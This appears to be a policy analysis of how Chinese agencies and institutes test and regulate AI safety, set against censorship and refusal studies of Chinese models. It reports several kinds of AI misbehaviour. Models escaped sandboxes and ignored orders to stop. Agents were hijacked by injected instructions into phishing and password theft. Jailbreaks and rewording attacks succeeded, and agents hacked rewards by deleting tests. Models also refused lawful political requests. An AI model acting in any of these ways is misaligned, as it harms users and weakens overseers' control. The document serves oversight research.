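| 2024 framework | Content, resistance to attacks, applications |
| Results published in 2025 | Hallucinations, security of coding models |
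| Version 2.0, February 2026 | The 2024 areas, plus frontier risks, use in particular industries, and agents |
| Results for early 2026 | Agents on users' devices |

The 2024 tests covered gender bias, violent content and "public order and morality". Elmgren and Guest also found tests for "appeals for rights" and "anti-human inclinations" in a model's answers, which might reflect concern about loss of control. Because these tests examined what a model wrote, they could flag a model that demanded rights only because it was imitating a science fiction story, and miss one that gave modest answers but would resist being switched off.

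In 2025 CAICT published results on only two subjects, hallucinations (invented facts) and the risks of coding models. It tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, and rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". AI Safety in China reports that people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. When asked to rewrite code for a malicious purpose, the models resisted only 53.7% of the time.

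This was serious testing of a real danger, but the danger was misuse rather than misbehaviour by the model itself.

In a November 2025 report, CAICT ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Leaks from chatbots in certain industries were a medium priority because they were likely, though not very severe. Loss of control was only "medium-low" because CAICT considered it unlikely in the near term, though extremely severe. The report still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation. Models escaped from their sandboxes in the summer of 2026, so CAICT's estimate of the likelihood of losing control now looks out of date.

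The report also makes it harder to explain China's priorities by which agency is in charge. CAICT belongs to MIIT, not the CAC, but it also published mostly on faults that were already common and easy to measure. It observed that Chinese benchmarks generally focus on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones pay more attention to frontier risks and malicious intentions.

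On 10 February 2026 CAICT added frontier risks to the benchmark. Version 2.0 covers deception, loss of control, self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields. It also has separate areas for agents and for industries such as energy, finance and transport. Concordia AI called it the most comprehensive revision so far.

Testing has been slower to expand. The first results after the revision showed that the tested agents struggled to refuse unsafe tasks. In April, Concordia AI said it was unclear when CAICT would test all the new risks. No CAICT scores for deception or loss of control appear to be public.

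Companies could register for a round of tests in June and July, with certificates and published results to follow, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A certificate helps a company sell its product, which is a reason to take part, but a company that expects a bad score can stay away. CAICT has also usually published its results without naming the models, so customers may learn that some failed but not which ones.

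### No power to stop a release

The CAC can in effect block a launch by refusing to complete a filing, but none of the research bodies can. They also have no legal right to examine another developer's model before release. CAICT could test the 15 coding models because anyone could download them. The Shanghai laboratory can study its own unfinished models, but it would need DeepSeek's permission to study DeepSeek's.

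The British and American institutes also began without the power to block a release, but they arranged access to models. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let the American institute test their models before release. No Chinese developer seems to have announced a similar agreement with a Chinese institute.

Companies give the CAC's provincial offices access to their models before launch, but the offices check content and don't test for deception. Researchers who test for deception usually have to wait for the release, which may be too late for open-weight models.

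AI Safety in China reports that Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, proposed giving the State Council the power to suspend the development or deployment of AI that poses extreme risks. Zhou wanted strict conditions to prevent abuse of the power and acknowledged that legal scholars disagreed on the need for a general AI law. If the proposal became law, the State Council would need someone to tell it when a model had become dangerous. The institutes could do this, but only if they could examine the model in time.

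### Missing budgets

China does not appear to publish totals for public spending on alignment research or on AI-related content control, data protection and network security, so it is impossible to say how spending on alignment compares with spending on the others. Even a published budget for the Shanghai laboratory would not show how much it spends on alignment, because the laboratory also builds models.

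No law guarantees the institutes a budget for alignment, so their backers can move the money to other work. *The State of AI Safety in China* reports that Chinese experts were discussing minimum funding levels for AI safety by the spring of 2024.

Britain's Alignment Project gives a rough idea of what a visible programme looks like. It has raised £27 million and announced 60 grants in its first round, according to UK AISI, the government institute that set it up. Companies and charities provided some of that money, so the total doesn't measure British public spending.

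Compulsory spending by companies is easier to compare. Companies with filed AI services in China must pay for keyword libraries, test questions and monitoring staff, all of which serve content control to some degree. The filing rules do not require them to fund alignment research. Even if the state funded content control and alignment research equally, these rules would create a larger market for content testing.

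The growth in research papers shows that Chinese alignment researchers are finding support somewhere. But the number of papers is a poor measure of funding, since a professor can write one with a few students and a downloaded model. Testing a frontier agent on long tasks takes far more computing power and staff.

### How findings reach regulators

Seats on drafting committees are the most direct route. Zhou Bowen and Wei Kai of CAICT are among the leaders of TC260's AI group. At the association's meeting in July 2026, a researcher from Zhou's laboratory presented a "Safety Capability Maturity Model" for AI. Three months earlier, TC260 had made the maturity of organisations' safety capabilities one of its priorities for the year. The laboratory may be preparing material for that standard, but the similar names don't prove it.

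The same experts hold several posts. Xue Lan advises the State Council, leads a Tsinghua institute and has chaired the science ministry's committee, on which Zeng Yi also sits. Zheng Nanning, the scientist who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned at the World AI Conference that July about losing control of self-improving AI. The public account of the Politburo session does not show whether he gave the leaders the same warning.

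These researchers' closest link to the CAC is the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. The conference is formally an international organisation based in Beijing, and CNCERT was among its founders. The conference runs its AI safety programme jointly with the Beijing institute. In March 2026 more than 50 experts, including people from CAICT, Huawei and the cybersecurity company 360, discussed plans for a report on frontier risks, according to the World Internet Conference (2026).

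The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) appeared in November. Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work. Two of the 11 people in the writing group came from the conference. Wei Kai was among the outside contributors.

They considered the most pressing risks to be crime and other misuse, false information, and failures in critical systems. They considered catastrophic risks less urgent because evidence of actual harm was limited, much as CAICT had reasoned a year earlier. For systems that could cause irreversible harm, they still recommended tests before deployment, limits set in advance, and a way for people to shut the system down. They also urged caution in developing superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds the best human performance in most important fields, until researchers could show that it was safe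 and controllable.

The report includes the Beijing institute's finding that some models did not obey an order to stop, so a result from outside the cyberspace agencies has appeared in a publication of the CAC's own conference. Ideas also moved in the other direction, as the report cites version 3.0 of TC260's Framework.

This has not become a rule, and the report states that it does not represent the position of any institution or country. A similar report in 2025 proposed international procedures for suspending dangerous experiments and halting deployment, but AI Safety in China found that the official summaries of that year's main conference sessions barely mentioned AI. The CAC and TC260 gave more attention to loss of control in 2026, but sandbox escapes and pressure from foreign governments are as plausible an explanation as the conference.

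### Who would act on a bad result

This division of work is defensible because universities and laboratories can try unproven methods, and TC260 can turn the reliable ones into standards. If an agency made every new test compulsory, companies would have to run many bad ones. Researchers outside the CAC can also probably publish awkward results more freely than its own staff.

But somebody has to act on the results. If a Shanghai official finds that a chatbot gives too many forbidden answers, the company has to fix it before it can complete the filing. The Beijing institute can publish a paper or tell the company if it finds that the same chatbot ignores orders to stop. An official who read the paper could ask questions, but the standard for the filing test would include no pass mark for obeying such orders.

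Asia Society, in *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog*, finds a similar weakness in both countries' governments. It argues that leaders can endorse cooperation on AI safety, but little will follow unless some agency can test models, set thresholds and authorise action. In China, the Shanghai laboratory has written thresholds, the Beijing institute has run tests and the CAC can hold up a launch, but no rule connects them.

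Several institutions in China therefore do alignment research, but none is responsible for regulating alignment. TC260's AI group is the most likely to take this on, because it brings the laboratory and CAICT together with the CAC's engineers. It could begin by adding to the mandatory standard for agents a test of whether they stop when ordered to.

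## Whether agency ownership shifts AI safety away from alignment

China's arrangement could lead to neglect of alignment even if no official opposes alignment research. The argument has three steps:

1. Agencies measure the risks that their existing tools can detect.
2. Companies hire people to deal with the risks that agencies measure.
3. Researchers follow the jobs and the money.

If all three are true, a cyberspace regulator would gradually shift AI safety towards content, data and network security without anyone intending it. The evidence is fairly good for what agencies measure, mixed for companies and poor for research.

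### What the CAC and MIIT measure

The CAC's filing test sets pass marks for avoiding forbidden answers but not for obeying an order to stop. Its inspectors seem to have had similar priorities. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, quote a Carnegie Endowment account of CAC teams that focused strongly on answers to politically sensitive questions when they audited models.

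The way people are used to thinking about AI governance may matter as much as the tools they have. Ran Guo, a researcher who attended AI events in Beijing and Shanghai in July 2026, had the impression that many Chinese practitioners and policymakers approach AI governance through data policy. Guo's account is in Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of reports from around that month's World AI Conference. However, one of the forums Guo attended was about data for AI, so data specialists were bound to be there.

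Comparing the CAC with a Chinese agency from a different background helps show whether the CAC's own background is the cause. The closest case is MIIT, whose academy CAICT tests AI products. If an internet regulator's habits were the main obstacle, CAICT should have taken up alignment much sooner, but it was only a little ahead. According to Concordia AI, CAICT added deception and loss of control to its benchmark seven months before TC260 warned about models deceiving their testers, but CAICT does not appear to have published scores for either.

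The two bodies are hard to compare directly because CAICT's tests are voluntary, so it can try out an uncertain one with little risk, while a bad test in the CAC's filing procedure could hold up hundreds of products. Still, the agency in charge does seem to influence which familiar problem comes first. The CAC concentrated on political text, while MIIT, which looks after industry, published on faults that make products unreliable or easy to misuse, and both took up alignment late.

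### Political refusals in Chinese models

If companies respond to what regulators measure, the effect should be visible in their models. For political content, it is.

Pan and Xu asked nine models, four of them Chinese, 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question in 100 separate conversations. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events censored on social media. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No foreign model refused more than 2.8% of the time. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

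Models sometimes refuse questions for reasons other than censorship. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about foreign ones, but also noted that a model sometimes declines because it lacks information about the person.

Pan and Xu tested several explanations other than regulation for the Chinese models' higher refusal rates. One was that the models might know less because Chinese training text is censored. But switching a model from Chinese to English changed its refusal rate much less than switching from a Chinese model to a foreign one. The gap also shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests that the Chinese models weren't just weaker or more likely to refuse in general. The ChatGLM version they used came out before the 2023 measures on generative AI took effect,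 so its low refusal rate fits the idea that regulation increased refusals. Its academic origins might explain the low rate just as well. Pan and Xu don't claim to have shown that regulation caused the refusals.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a tighter design in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition. Each request had three versions, set in China, abroad and in an invented place, that differed only in the place names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set abroad and 28.5% of those set in the invented place. Four American models refused 23% of the requests set in China and almost none of the others.

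The Chinese models also refused 60% of requests to organise people, compared with 33% of requests to express an opinion. They were more likely to refuse organising requests even when the campaign supported the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media had found the same concern with collective action by 2013, long before anyone regulated chatbots. The CAC's filing rules call collective action "social mobilisation", but the concern is the party's, and another agency would probably have passed it on to AI companies too.

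Liu and colleagues also compared Chinese and American models more broadly, testing whether the gap between them was larger for harmful political requests than for other harmful requests. It was 18 percentage points larger, but this difference wasn't statistically significant, and it disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

### From refusing to steering

A model can also avoid a subject while appearing to answer. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, asked each of nine open-weight models 16 accusatory or provocative questions in Chinese. Another AI model then rated the answers' slant from 1 (neutral) to 5 (party propaganda). The results for Alibaba's Qwen models show a change over time.

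| Model | Released | Refused | Average slant of other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 6% | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 25% | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B and 9B | February 2026 | 0% | 5.00 |

The filing test may have encouraged this change. It limits refusals but accepts recitals of the official position, so a company has a reason to replace refusals with slanted answers. This is a guess about Alibaba's motives, and the samples are small, since 25% of 16 questions is only four refusals. Liu and colleagues found something similar with a larger set of questions. In Chinese, 23% of the Chinese models' political answers avoided the task without openly refusing it, compared with 2% in English.

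Companies under the same rules still made different choices. Human reviewers in Frank's study classed 94% of Qwen2.5's Chinese answers as propaganda, and 78% of those from a small DeepSeek model. They classed none of the answers from Zhipu's GLM-4 as propaganda and judged 88% of them accurate. In a separate screen, Frank compared models' responses to sensitive questions about China with their responses to matching questions about other countries. Baidu's Ernie censored the Chinese subjects far more often, while Kimi K2 and one version of DeepSeek V3 showed little difference. If regulation alone determined how models answer, Chinese models' answers should be more alike.

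### Censorship in downloaded weights

Downloading a model gets around filters on the company's servers, but not behaviour trained into the weights. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) report in *R1dacted* that DeepSeek trained censorship into R1's weights. They collected about 10,000 English prompts that R1 censored and that three other models classified as harmless. The censorship persisted in the downloadable version of R1.

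Naseh and colleagues chose prompts that R1 had already censored, so the collection can't show how often R1 censors ordinary questions. It is more useful for comparing models. DeepSeek's V3 censored about 13% of the same prompts. Six smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers each censored 0.3% or less.

In July 2026 the American company CTGT also found that censorship did not carry over to a model it had distilled from DeepSeek V4 Flash, as Albergotti (2026) reports in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. CTGT tested only one pair of models, and it sells distilled models, though none based on Chinese ones.

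But distillation doesn't reliably remove the slant. Frank's reviewers classed most of the small DeepSeek model's answers as propaganda, and that model was also distilled from R1. Naseh and colleagues tested the distilled models in English and counted stock answers and refusals, while Frank's reviewers read answers in Chinese and judged their content.

Language also made a difference for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested in November 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reported that the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English. An English-speaking user could therefore underestimate how heavily a model is censored.

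The effect can be tiny in ordinary office work. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) recorded 18 refusals in 23,736 attempts by Chinese models to answer questions about company reports. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the state-owned company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. The refusals also depended on which service ran the model, since an intermediary can hide the developer's filter from testers.

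None of these studies measured whether content control had displaced alignment work. But Frank found that in most of the models examined, the internal signal for political sensitivity was separate from the one for refusing harmful requests. Training a model to avoid discussing Tiananmen therefore probably has little effect on its safety in other respects.

Adding censorship to a model can also take little training data. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 training examples. The resulting model censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and its scores on mathematics and science tests hardly changed. Most of the effort in content control probably goes into the question banks, keyword libraries and monitoring staff that the CAC requires. If content control does displace alignment work, it more likely takes up employees' time than computing power.

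### Misuse and loss of control in Concordia AI's monitor

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform covers dangers that the filing test leaves out. In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated.

The platform rates both what models can do and how safe they are, and its risk index appears to combine the two. If so, a model's index can rise because the model has become more capable, even if its safeguards haven't changed. For each type of danger, Concordia AI also tracks the highest index that any model has reached so far. According to *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, on an earlier round in 2025, this maximum had risen by:

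- 50% for loss of control
- 38% for biological risks
- 31% for cyberattacks
- 17% for chemical risks

A single bad model can push up a maximum, so these figures are a poor guide to typical models. Foreign models were at both ends of the range. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families had consistently low indices for every type of danger, while xAI's Grok had a sharp rise in its index for loss of control. Among Chinese families, DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax had early spikes in cyber, biological and chemical risk, followed by declines. Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply in biological risk.

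The low scores for GPT and Claude show that a company could do better with the methods available at the time. Grok's results show that a company can do badly on loss of control even when it has no Chinese regulator.

The declines for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax count against the argument that companies work only on what agencies measure. Their developers seem to have reduced the danger of the models helping with weapons or malware, even though the filing test's 31 risks don't include such help. They may have expected officials to treat it as banned content anyway, or they may have had foreign customers in mind.

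In August 2026, Concordia AI reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched version 2.0 of the platform weeks earlier. If the new version changed the scale, the August figures may not be comparable with the trends reported in May.

### What companies choose to work on

There is direct evidence that Chinese companies respond to content enforcement. Pan and Xu quote the CAC as saying that, during its 2025 campaign against AI misuse, Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources and set strict standards for collecting text from the web, and that the security company 360 and another firm improved their software for blocking politically sensitive and pornographic material. The CAC had an interest in making its campaign look successful, but these are the changes one would expect companies to make.

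Interviews support the same conclusion. Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society talked to people in the industry around the July 2026 conference and found that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treated safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority, and gave little attention to loss of control. Contacts close to the regulators described the working definition of safety as security and information control. Graylin doesn't name these people or say how many there were, so we can't easily tell how representative they are.

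Graylin's co-author Paul Triolo attended the same conference and was more impressed. He saw a major change in Chinese thinking about AI safety over the previous year, and argued that the Shanghai AI Laboratory no longer treated safety mainly as content moderation or compliance. The two accounts are compatible if the change began in research institutions and had not yet reached most companies. Both predate version 3.0 of TC260's Framework, which made it harder for companies to see loss of control as a foreign concern.

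In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, Lee (2026) suggests that Chinese developers prioritize political content rules over catastrophic risks because breaking those rules can endanger their business immediately, while a catastrophe caused by a future model is distant and uncertain. Lee also cites a report that DeepSeek tests its models for frontier risks but doesn't publish the results. If the report is correct, outsiders will underestimate how much safety work Chinese companies are doing.

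Several developments in autumn 2026 fit badly with a pure compliance explanation. Concordia AI's newsletter reported that:

- ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok, had a new safety department
- Zhipu had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages
- DeepSeek was working to reduce "reward hacking" by agents, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly
- Moonshot was taking steps to curb cyberattacks with Kimi

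Zhipu's staged release is probably the best counter-example. Releasing a model in stages gives a developer time to find problems before everyone has access, and the CAC's filing rules don't require it. Concordia AI reported Zhipu's release four days before TC260 published Framework 3.0, so Zhipu wasn't responding to the published text, though it may have known what the framework would say.

ByteDance's "safety department" is harder to interpret, because its staff could be studying how agents deceive people or writing better filters for forbidden text. DeepSeek's work on reward hacking is clearly closer to alignment research. It is also commercially useful, since customers don't want a coding agent that passes its tests by deleting them. Companies may therefore do some alignment work to improve their products, regardless of what their regulator measures.

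### Whether research has moved away from alignment

Concordia AI's counts of frontier safety papers by Chinese researchers rose steeply between 2023 and mid-2026, while the CAC and TC260 were extending their control over AI safety. Chinese work on alignment should have stagnated in that period if companies hired mainly for compliance and researchers followed company hiring.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposes ways to protect advanced systems from attackers and to reduce the risk that people lose control of them. The laboratory was able to study loss of control without a filing requirement.

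The counts cover frontier safety, which is broader than alignment and includes preventing people from using models to build weapons. AI research was also growing overall, so alignment's share of it could have grown more slowly than the counts suggest, or fallen. A fair test of displacement would compare these papers with Chinese papers on content filtering, data protection and network security over the same period. It would also have to consider whether alignment research would have grown faster under a different agency.

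Even so, the inference from company hiring to research looks like the weakest step in the argument, because universities and state-backed laboratories do most of the research and don't depend on companies' compliance budgets. In Lee's view, the frontier-risk community has much less institutional authority than the security and industrial agencies. The arrangement may therefore have limited alignment researchers' influence more than their output.

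### Other explanations

The party's own priorities could explain much of the pattern. Lee describes the CAC and the Ministry of State Security as favouring control, and MIIT and the economic planners as favouring rapid adoption, but notes that they all answer to the same party centre. If the party gave MIIT responsibility for AI safety, MIIT would still have to keep forbidden political text out of chatbots.

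But the agencies' own tools also matter, not just the party's priorities. The best evidence is the gap between what leaders ask for and what the agencies test. Party leaders have called for AI oversight since 2024, and Xi has said that AI should remain under human control, but the filing test still doesn't check whether a model stops when told to. The agencies moved much faster on labelling, where they knew how to write the rule.

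Commercial competition is another explanation, and it can weaken safety work even without a content regulator, as American companies show. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Chinese companies also face pressure to get their products into use. According to Lee, the government wants adoption of AI agents and new smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

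Scarce computing power may also play a part. Several people told Graylin that American chip restrictions left Chinese laboratories with fewer resources for testing and made them more likely to cut corners. These people have an interest in saying this because they want the chips. The shortage could explain why companies run few long tests of agents, but it doesn't explain well why the filing procedure includes none. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance has already tested whether models comply when a person tells them to stop, so the computing power required isn't prohibitive.

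Alignment testing is also immature everywhere. The Future of Life Institute found that the industry's weakest area was "existential safety", which includes preventing a loss of control, and no company scored above C-. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, largely from public documents. Alibaba, DeepSeek, America's xAI and France's Mistral didn't answer the institute's survey. A company that keeps its safety work private may therefore get a worse grade than it deserves. The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risks, so its standards are demanding, but it applied them to American companies too.

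The available evidence can't separate these explanations. Every Chinese developer deals with the CAC, the party and a shortage of the best chips, so Chinese models differ from foreign ones in several ways at once. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their study of refusals, as do Pan and Xu. Comparing MIIT with the CAC holds the party constant, but the two agencies' tests also differ in legal force. The agencies were the same in 2024 and 2026, but by 2026 models had begun to escape from sandboxes, which would have got any regulator's attention. China never gave the job to a new institute in 2023, so nobody can observe what one would have measured.

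### The case for keeping the agencies in charge

Even if the arrangement delayed alignment tests, replacing it might delay them further. The CAC can already hold up the launch of a public chatbot. A new safety institute would need legal powers, staff and access to companies' models, and the CAC, MIIT and the police might all resist giving up part of their authority. The quickest way for officials to find out whether models obey an order to stop would be to add a test to a procedure that more than 1,200 services have already completed.

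The agencies can also write rules quickly, as they did with the 2023 measures on generative AI. A fast process can produce bad tests, but it lets regulators correct them sooner.

Triolo adds that China often divides work on strategic technologies, such as semiconductors and quantum technology, among overlapping institutions. But he admits that integrating the AI safety bodies into a trusted system for independent evaluation is still a challenge.

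Agent security gives defenders of agency ownership their best technical argument. AI Safety in China found limits on autonomy in TC260's 2026 report on agents, and these limits can stop an agent whether an attacker has hijacked it or it misbehaves by itself. Some alignment researchers work on the same kind of control. They assume that a model might be untrustworthy and try to limit the damage it could do. Security engineers are used to distrusting programs, so they may be better prepared for a deceptive agent than a regulator who expects software to follow instructions.

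But a cybersecurity regulator doesn't guarantee secure models. NIST evaluated DeepSeek's models and found that agents based on the most secure one, R1-0528, were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole users' passwords. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

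Political restrictions weren't robust either. When the Chinese models in Liu and colleagues' study refused political requests in English, an automated attack that reworded the requests got the models to comply in 74.5% of cases.

NIST is part of the US government, which has an interest in making Chinese models look unsafe, and R1-0528 came out before the 2025 chatbot standard took effect and before TC260's 2026 work on agents. But the finding that DeepSeek's agents were easy to hijack is still a problem for both sides of the argument. If having a cybersecurity regulator automatically pushed companies towards cybersecurity, those agents should have been hard to hijack. The filing test measured forbidden answers and refusals but set no pass mark for resisting hijacking, so a company could pass it with an agent that gave away its users' passwords.
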